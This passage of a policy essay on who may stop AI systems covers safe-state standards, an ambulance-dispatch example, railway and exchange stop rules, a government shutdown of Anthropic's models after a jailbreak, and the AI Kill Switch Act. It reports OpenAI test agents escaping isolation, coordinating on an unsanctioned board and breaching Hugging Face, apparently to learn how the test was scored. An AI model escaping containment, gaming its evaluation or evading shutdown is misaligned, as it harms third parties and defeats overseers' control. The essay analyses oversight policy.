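The most relevant published standard is ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as TS 8200. This voluntary guidance defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Read literally, that definition is too strict for many systems, because stopping a service people rely on nearly always has some unwanted consequence. The test of least harm is easier to apply.

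Other parts of TS 8200 are more practical. It counts uncertain states as unsafe, which would rule out the half-moved customer records, at least until someone establishes what the agent had finished. It also requires a controllable system to show its state to whoever controls it, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The furniture maker's purchasing agent would have failed the first requirement.

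TS 8200 recommends that each system state be meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified staff and be reachable through defined operations. "Running with payments disabled" could meet all four. "Running in a degraded mode" means little until someone specifies which functions remain. The specification also treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the AI task and one that controls it from outside. This separation supports using ordinary software to carry out the stop.

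TS 8200 describes how to make a system controllable but deliberately does not specify who controls it. European companies were waiting for a different standard. AESIA pointed them to prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development in December 2025.

### An ambulance system that starts to err

In an invented case, a city's ambulance service uses an AI system that transcribes emergency calls, ranks them by urgency, chooses an ambulance and sends it. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives a very similar system as an example of high-risk AI. If the service is a public authority and the system was already running before December 2027, the stop requirement might not apply until August 2030.

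The system handles 40 calls an hour. One afternoon a bridge closes, the system's map doesn't register the closure, and about five patients an hour wait an extra 12 minutes while their ambulances turn round. That is 60 minutes of added waiting for every hour the fault continues. A hospital across the river notices the late arrivals and asks the service to stop the system. The service has four stopped states to choose from:

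1. Everything off. The screens go blank, and dispatchers use telephones, radios and paper.
2. Frozen. Ambulances already sent continue, but new calls wait in a queue until someone resumes the system or takes over.
3. Manual dispatch. The system still transcribes calls and shows where the ambulances are, but people rank the calls and send the crews.
4. Manual dispatch across the river only. The system continues to handle every other call.

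Suppose that working on paper adds four minutes to every call and manual dispatch with a live map adds one. Ten calls an hour require crossing the river. For the frozen state, assume the worst case, in which nobody takes over for an hour. Calls arriving evenly through that hour would then wait 30 minutes on average.

| Stopped state | Waiting avoided per hour | Waiting caused per hour | Reversibility |
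|---|---|---|---|
| Everything off | 60 minutes | 160 minutes | Slow, as staff must first enter the calls they handled on paper |
| Frozen | 60 minutes | 1,200 minutes | Immediate |
| Manual dispatch | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | A few minutes, with records up to date |
| Manual across the river only | 60 minutes, if the bridge is the only fault | 10 minutes | A few minutes |

On these figures, switching everything off is worse than leaving the fault alone. Freezing the system is the easiest stop to undo but by far the most harmful, because resuming it can't undo the patients' half-hour wait. An easily reversed command can therefore have effects that are hard to reverse.

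The narrowest option causes the least delay, but only if the bridge really is the whole problem. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and let *L* be the waiting, in minutes per hour, that would continue if it isn't. Handling only the cross-river calls by hand is then better than full manual dispatch when

10 + (1 − *p*)*L* < 40

If the remaining fault would cause 60 minutes of delay an hour, the dispatchers need to be more than 50 per cent sure of their diagnosis. If it might cause 300 minutes, perhaps because the system is also ranking heart attacks too low, they need to be more than 90 per cent sure. They probably won't be that sure in the first few minutes, so it makes sense to begin with full manual dispatch and hand the unaffected calls back to the system once someone has confirmed the cause.

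Total delay in minutes is a crude measure, since a 12-minute delay to a cardiac arrest may matter more than a short delay to every sprained ankle in the city. Weighting the calls by urgency would make the fault look worse, and might make working on paper look better than letting the fault continue. Freezing the system would probably still be a poor choice, because cardiac arrest calls would wait too.

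Under manual dispatch the system should also hide its own choice of ambulance. If the recommendation stays on screen for a person to confirm, a busy dispatcher may well click "accept". Article 14 warns of this automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Transcription can stay on. The European Commission places a tool that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out key words outside the high-risk category for emergency services. None of the four states turns round an ambulance already heading for the closed bridge, so someone has to radio the crew.

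### A procedure for choosing

The deployer and the developer can settle most of this before the system goes into use:

1. List what people depend on the system to do, and decide who will do each of those things if it stops.
2. List the stopped states that the system can actually enter, and record who controls each one and how to reach them.
3. Estimate the harm that each state would cause for as long as the stop is likely to last, and compare it with the harm of letting the fault continue.
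4. Reject any state that relies on the part most likely to be faulty, unless a cruder stop stands behind it.
5. Among the rest, choose the narrowest state that would end the harm even if the first diagnosis were somewhat wrong. Decide in advance what would justify moving to a broader one.
6. Make that state the default response to a valid stop command, so that an outsider has only to report the harm and need not know how the system works. For the ambulance service, the hospital's call would put the system into manual dispatch.

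## Deciding who may give the command

If a phone call from a hospital can switch an ambulance service's AI system to manual dispatch, the service has to decide beforehand whose calls it will act on. A short list of callers may leave out the people who see the harm first, but a long one lets in people who are mistaken or stand to gain from a stop. Railways faced this problem more than a century ago and let almost anyone stop a train, while allowing very few people to restart it.

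### Who may stop a train

Canada's current operating rules, in Transport Canada's *Signals*, count "any object waved violently by anyone on or near the track" as a stop signal. The person waving doesn't need a uniform, training or a reason that the driver can check. A driver who can't tell what a signal means, or which train it is for, must also treat it as a stop signal. DCNRHS (2021), a railway history society, reprints an almost identically worded rule about waved objects from the Grand Trunk Railway's rule book of June 1911.

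Railway employees have more specific powers, and in some cases duties. If the driver is speeding or ignoring a signal, the other crew members must say so, and if that doesn't work they must act themselves, with an emergency stop if necessary. Any employee who discovers a hazard must do everything they can to stop the trains it might affect, by flag, radio, telephone or any other available means. The employee in charge of a work zone decides when a train may enter it. The dispatcher gives or withholds permission to use the main track. Equipment such as positive train control can brake a train that is about to exceed its permission, but can't extend it.

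Far fewer people can undo a stop than can order one. When a flagman stops a train, it may not move until that flagman gives the instruction. Workers repairing a parked train hang a blue flag on it, and while the flag is there nobody may move the train or couple anything to it. Only workers of the same class may take the flag down, so a driver who is sure the repairers have gone home still has to find one to remove it. The rule is inconvenient, but the people who asked for the stop are usually the ones who know whether the danger has passed.

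Some simple arithmetic supports this arrangement. Suppose that each of *n* people near the track has a probability *q* of noticing a danger and signalling, independently of the others. The probability that they all miss it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 30 per cent, one person misses 70 per cent of dangers, but five people together miss only about 17 per cent. If any of the five may also release the train, and each would do so too early 2 per cent of the time, the probability of a premature release rises from 2 per cent to 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. Giving more people both powers therefore makes stops more reliable but releases less reliable. It also produces more false stops, which a railway can tolerate because most delay trains by only a few minutes.

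The assumption that people act independently is optimistic. Everyone who walked past the escalator's stop button near Boston had the authority to press it, but perhaps each of them saw that the others were calm and concluded that nothing was wrong. People may not use a right that everyone has, which is a good reason to give employees a duty to stop the system as well.

### Exchanges, driverless cars and the power grid

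Stock exchanges have had to decide who may stop other people's software, because trading programs can send faulty orders much faster than a person can cancel them. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, both the trading firm and the exchange must have a "kill functionality". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. The Commission's companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), covers the venues.

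A venue must be able to suspend a member's access, or that of a single trader. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, a copy of the relevant article from Britain's financial regulator, lists who may set this in motion:

- the venue itself
- the member concerned
- a clearing member, which is a firm that guarantees trades
- the central counterparty, which stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if one of them defaults, where its own rules allow it to ask
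- the financial regulator

The power to cancel orders is narrower. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the venue uses it when a member asks because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator or the regulator starts a suspension. A separate power lets the venue cancel completed trades when its own systems malfunction.

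The clearing member and the central counterparty are third parties with a recognised right to ask for a stop, because they may have to pay for the member's mistakes. Other traders may also lose money to a runaway program, but they don't have this right, presumably because they might profit from a rival's suspension. They can only complain to the venue, which may not act.

The provision on duplicate orders would work well for the furniture maker's purchasing agent. If the hinge supplier sold through an online marketplace with an exchange's powers, the marketplace could delete the 840 orders and suspend the agent's access without having to reach anyone at the furniture maker. This would also protect every other supplier on the site.

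California gives certain officials power over driverless cars that belong to private companies. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cars with no human operator on board. Whenever such cars are on public roads, the manufacturer must staff an emergency telephone line, and a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach an operator in the same time. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. The last two options matter because a stationary car may be blocking a fire engine. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it.

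Officials can also clear a whole area by sending the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that specifies the place and how long the restriction should last. Within two minutes of receiving it, the manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and the section sets no deadline for the last car to leave. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that a company whose cars violate a restriction may have its permit limited or suspended.

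The officials include emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders. A pedestrian has no right to command a driverless car, but anyone can call the emergency number and reach a dispatcher who does. So anyone may report a danger, a trained person decides whether it justifies a command, and somebody who understands the car carries it out. This takes longer than stopping a train by waving a coat, but the operator only has to check whether the caller is an official rather than judge every stranger's story.

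A geofence also differs from a flagman's stop in that it expires after a stated period unless an official extends it, whereas a train must wait for the flagman however long that takes. Automatic expiry makes sense for a street closure that a busy fire crew might forget to lift, but it would be dangerous for someone still working underneath a train when the period ran out.

An official who wants to start sending geofencing messages must first notify the manufacturer, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A fire department that waits until the day of a large fire to notify the manufacturer will have only the telephone line.

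Texas law lets the grid operator have the power cut to some large data centres. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new sites, many of them data centres, that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after the end of that year. They must have equipment that lets the local utility disconnect them when ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, has to order power cuts in a shortage. As an emergency stop for AI, this would be too broad and unreliable. ERCOT has no reason to know what the computers are doing, so a disconnection would treat a hospital's diagnostic model and a runaway agent alike. Both might also keep running, since data centres usually have generators and the law allows ERCOT to have sites with enough backup power switch over to it. But the law settles who can order a disconnection and requires the equipment before a site connects, which is much easier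 than adding them afterwards.

Exchanges know their members, a driverless car has a manufacturer with a permit, and a data centre has a utility account, so a person who wants a stop can find out whom to ask. Even a well-equipped victim of an AI agent may be unable to find out whom to ask.

### Who could have stopped OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that should have been isolated from one another and from the internet broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The agents were part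 of an internal test, not a deployed product, but they still broke into a third party's systems.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and one person from the research organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July and didn't examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of that response comes largely from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the report made it look, though several of the details are unflattering.

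| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline. Its cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. |
| 11 July, 04:38 UTC | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's systems for the first time. |
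| 12 July | A large share of the agents' runs end at the same moment. METR could not establish why. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
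| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and realise that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out the alerts that matter, flagged the intrusion. The company shut the agents out about two days after they first obtained its data. Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so the police could hardly order the operator to stop.

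OpenAI began stopping the runs 8 days and 13 hours after the first theft of data. Only about five and a half hours of that time came after the alert on 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems and had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

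But better detection alone might not have been enough. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They could have stopped the run but decided that it wasn't necessary. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's importance at the time. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

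The call on 17 July looks like another missed chance to stop the agents. OpenAI was asking about its own data, and apparently neither company suspected that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. Three days later, OpenAI's responders asked about Hugging Face credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had also found an OpenAI server's name while investigating. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found that name. If it was by the 17th, a question about it on the call could have led OpenAI to stop the agents two days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but on 19 July agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems.

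Several other companies could have stopped a small part of the activity. The agents were using an account at a storage service and a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Either company could have taken away one of these tools by shutting down what was on its own machines. Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and this took several days. It had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but did not halt all training and inference of the internal model most responsible until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had missed from the same family. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own infrastructure before the two teams were in touch.

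OpenAI has since changed its rule for doubtful cases. Staff are on call at all hours to respond to severe alerts from its monitoring. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is close to the Canadian rule for an unclear hand signal. Under such a rule, the staff on call on 27 June would probably have had to pause the run, because the alarm was genuine. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although the people who made this estimate already knew what the monitoring had to find.

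OpenAI is also clarifying who on its own teams may pause an activity, who tells the affected parties and who approves a restart. The next company to find unknown agents in its systems would still have to work out whose they were before it could ask anyone to stop them.

### The candidates compared

The table compares seven possible holders of stop authority. The middle columns describe what each can usually do today, and the last is a judgement about incentives.

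| Candidate | What it can see | What it can switch off | Motive to misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Its own task and the system's responses | Its own session or agent | Usually weak, though a stop might help to hide a mistake |
| Affected outsider | The harm to itself, often before anyone else, but not always whose system is causing it | The system's access to its own accounts, website or network | Harming a rival, escaping a contract or extorting money |
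| Deployer | Its agents' logs and purpose, but not always their effects on others | Its agents, their credentials and their tools | Avoiding a commitment the agent has made; also a motive to keep running, since stopping costs money |
| Developer | Patterns of use across many customers, if it keeps and examines records | One account, all inference or the whole model, if it hosts the model | Cutting off a customer that competes with it |
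| Cloud host | Computing load, network traffic and who pays the bill | Servers, accounts or a whole site | Favouring its own AI products over a customer's |
| Emergency service | The scene and what callers report | Very little directly; in California, driverless cars through the manufacturer's operator | Clearing away a nuisance that isn't an emergency |
| Regulator | Incident reports and whatever it can demand, often late | Usually nothing directly, though it may be able to order others to act | Political pressure, or punishing a company it dislikes |

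Emergency services and outsiders affected by an AI system may know within minutes that something is wrong, but the deployer, the developer and the cloud host have the strongest controls for stopping it. One remedy would be to give affected outsiders their own means of switching the system off. A less drastic one is to require the companies that already have such controls to consider reports from outsiders and emergency services.

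In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that companies have begun asking AI vendors for kill-switch provisions in their contracts. A supplier could likewise require its customers to name a person who can stop their purchasing agents at any hour. However, contracts don't help people who aren't party to them. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't give those people the power to order a stop either, because it would leave the decision to the US Department of Homeland Security, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

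### Should affected outsiders have a right to stop?

The main argument for such a right is that the outsider suffers the harm while the operator pays for the stop, so an operator left to decide alone will tend to wait for more evidence. The outsider may also recognize the problem sooner. Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI began to stop them. A request without legal force can sit in a customer-support queue over the weekend, but a right would require the operator to stop the system or promptly explain why it won't.

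However, an outsider who sees the harm often misjudges its source. Hugging Face had detailed logs and outside forensic specialists, and it still couldn't identify the model. Two weeks after its first announcement, it corrected what it had published about other organisations. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the correction made clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's deployment. A small business with no security staff would accuse the wrong company more often. If its accusation could stop a whole model, thousands of unrelated customers would lose access because of the error.

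The railway rule also depends on few people being beside any given stretch of track, whereas a popular AI model can affect people anywhere. If a million people could each stop the model, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so by mistake on a given day, someone would stop it by mistake on about 63 per cent of days, even if nobody abused the power.

These objections are strong against a right to stop a whole model but fairly weak against a right to be left alone. Suppose the hinge supplier could require the furniture maker's agent to place no more orders with it. The supplier can see that the orders are absurd, and if it is wrong, it mainly loses its own sales. The furniture maker may run short of hinges, but its other purchases continue. The agent should obey this kind of stop immediately, and people can dispute it afterwards.

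Stopping the agent's dealings with everyone else should require a second person's judgement. The supplier's report could oblige the deployer to decide within a fixed time, and a public official could overrule a refusal to stop. A dispatcher plays a similar role between a pedestrian and a driverless car. The agent should also need the supplier's agreement before ordering from it again, because the supplier knows whether the backlog has cleared. But the supplier shouldn't be able to veto the agent's other business, because it could use that power to extort the furniture maker.

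A right to be left alone would not help everyone. If a chatbot is defaming someone to other people, that person has no conversation with it to end, and a pedestrian in front of a driverless car needs the car to stop altogether. Such people would have to rely on the deployer or an official.

The right would also be useless if its holder didn't know whom to notify. If Hugging Face had held it on 13 July, the company wouldn't have known for another week. Agents would need to carry an identifier that leads to their operator, and the operator would need a staffed line like the one California requires for driverless cars. Even that might not have been enough in July, because the agents were trying to get around their restrictions and might have removed or forged the identifier. Hugging Face would then still have needed OpenAI to recognise its own agents.

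## Government orders to shut down a model

Unlike Hugging Face in July 2026, a government that wants to stop a well-known commercial model knows which company to contact. But it also needs legal authority and a way to correct its mistakes. In June 2026 the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, the first time any government had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Legislators have since proposed powers designed for shutting down models.

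### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the affair to a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

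Officials tried for hours on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

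Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m., some four hours and forty minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept running.

The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That could make a similar future order more precise, but only if customers provide more personal information.

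### The reported 90-minute deadline

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. That deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the written order. Some accounts, including HSF Kramer's, describe the 90 minutes as the time the Commerce Department allowed for complying with its written directive, but the evidence for the phone deadline is better.

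Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also attributes the 90 minutes to a source familiar with Anthropic, possibly the same person. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the White House instead says export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic says the written order took effect immediately. So the 90 minutes was probably an informal demand that the company let pass, and the models went offline about nine hours after it.

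### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used what exporters call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves. Commerce has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, usually naming particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

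The letter later became public, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off Canadians. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

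It is harder to say whether giving foreigners access to a hosted model exports anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone using a hosted model sends prompts and gets answers without receiving the weights. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

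The government's best reply is probably that a rival with enough access to a model could copy much of what its weights can do through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review is unconvinced, because the same rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it.

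Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, took a more favorable view of the legal authority, calling it plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a model's answers about carrying out a cyberattack. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law was inadequate.

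Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead. The export statute exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may have had little left to decide.

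### How serious the jailbreak was

The government gave more than one reason for the order. In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate suspicion that the Chinese government might already have had access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

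Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were fair, withdrawing Fable took almost nothing away from attackers.

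Anthropic ran the tests and had the most to gain from the result, but some outsiders took its side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the two sides' accounts cannot both be true and that no public evidence shows which one is. But in both accounts, officials warned of a jailbreak and Anthropic treated it as minor, so the main disagreement is about how serious the jailbreak was. An independent expert with access to Amazon's report could perhaps have determined that in a few days.

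Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the shutdown order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. Anthropic says that researchers at the centre have tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and agree that both sets are extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what in their work called for an emergency shutdown.

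### How the models came back

Mythos returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The News International's *Trump Administration likely to unblock Anthropic Fable 5 soon* (2026) puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Returning Mythos first makes some sense if the fear was that the model would reach the wrong people, since the government could vet 100 organisations but not the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to tighten the controls again.

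The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable on 1 July after about eighteen days without it.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming work than before. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Neither side has published a test that Fable had to pass. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

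The order also affected other developers. An executive order of 2 June had invited companies to voluntarily share powerful models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part. A power to stop a model after release can therefore work much like a licensing requirement before release, even though no legislature has created one.

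### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The text is dated 13 July, so the bill was already under way when the incident made it urgent, as the train control bill was before Chatsworth. Lieu's office also cites the June order in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), complaining that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

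The bill would apply to companies that offer others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore release a very capable model in January and stay outside the law until the following year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually and could close that gap.

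The Secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
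- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second requires any harm. The fourth could apply very broadly if officials read it literally, because AI agents often pursue unintended goals in trivial ways.

The power is narrow in another respect, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Even a very credible warning would not be enough. The bill mentions evidence of a "credible risk" only in a passage on the controls that companies might have to build. Its supporters describe a broader power. Lieu's office says the government could order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk".

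The bill might not have covered either of the incidents that its sponsors cite. The fear with Fable was that people would bypass the safeguards and misuse the model, but a successful jailbreak alone probably does not fit any of the four categories. OpenAI's agents clearly pursued a goal nobody had given them, but they did so during a test, and the definition excludes incidents in "structured testing". The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents escape from it. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text before an emergency occurs.

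The Secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. House text sets no standard of proof for the finding. The action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down.

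The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable." The bill sets no deadline for the stop itself, though an order presumably could. The government would then have to verify the stop by audit, inspection or some other forensic review.

A company that objects would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the system's daily revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

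An order would have no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for lifting one. A mistaken order could last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. The Secretary would have to report every order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

The reporting rule could also delay a response. A company would have 15 days to tell the government about an incident, so the Secretary might learn of it two weeks too late. California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

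### SB 1047 and other proposals

Parts of the federal bill resemble California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 also used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, along with one for the amount of computation. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. To force a shutdown, the state's attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a judge to grant an injunction, since no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

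Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires safety plans and incident reports but no shutdown capability. The AI Kill Switch Act would revive SB 1047's shutdown capability requirement nationally and give the executive branch the power to issue orders, which SB 1047 did not.

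Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If Anthropic's account of the June order is accurate, that order would have fallen well short of this standard. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to reword that provision.

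In Britain, supporters of a shutdown power tried to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Hale (2026) reported in September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline's objection is that Britain would still face the superintelligent systems built in America. A British order could stop a foreign company from serving British users but would have much less effect on what it did elsewhere.

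### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act already allows authorities to take AI systems off the market. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that suspects an AI system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. Article 82 allows action against a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

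Under the Act, *withdrawal* keeps a system from reaching new customers, while *recall* can include disabling it for those who already have it. Only a recall that disables the system has the effect of a stop command.

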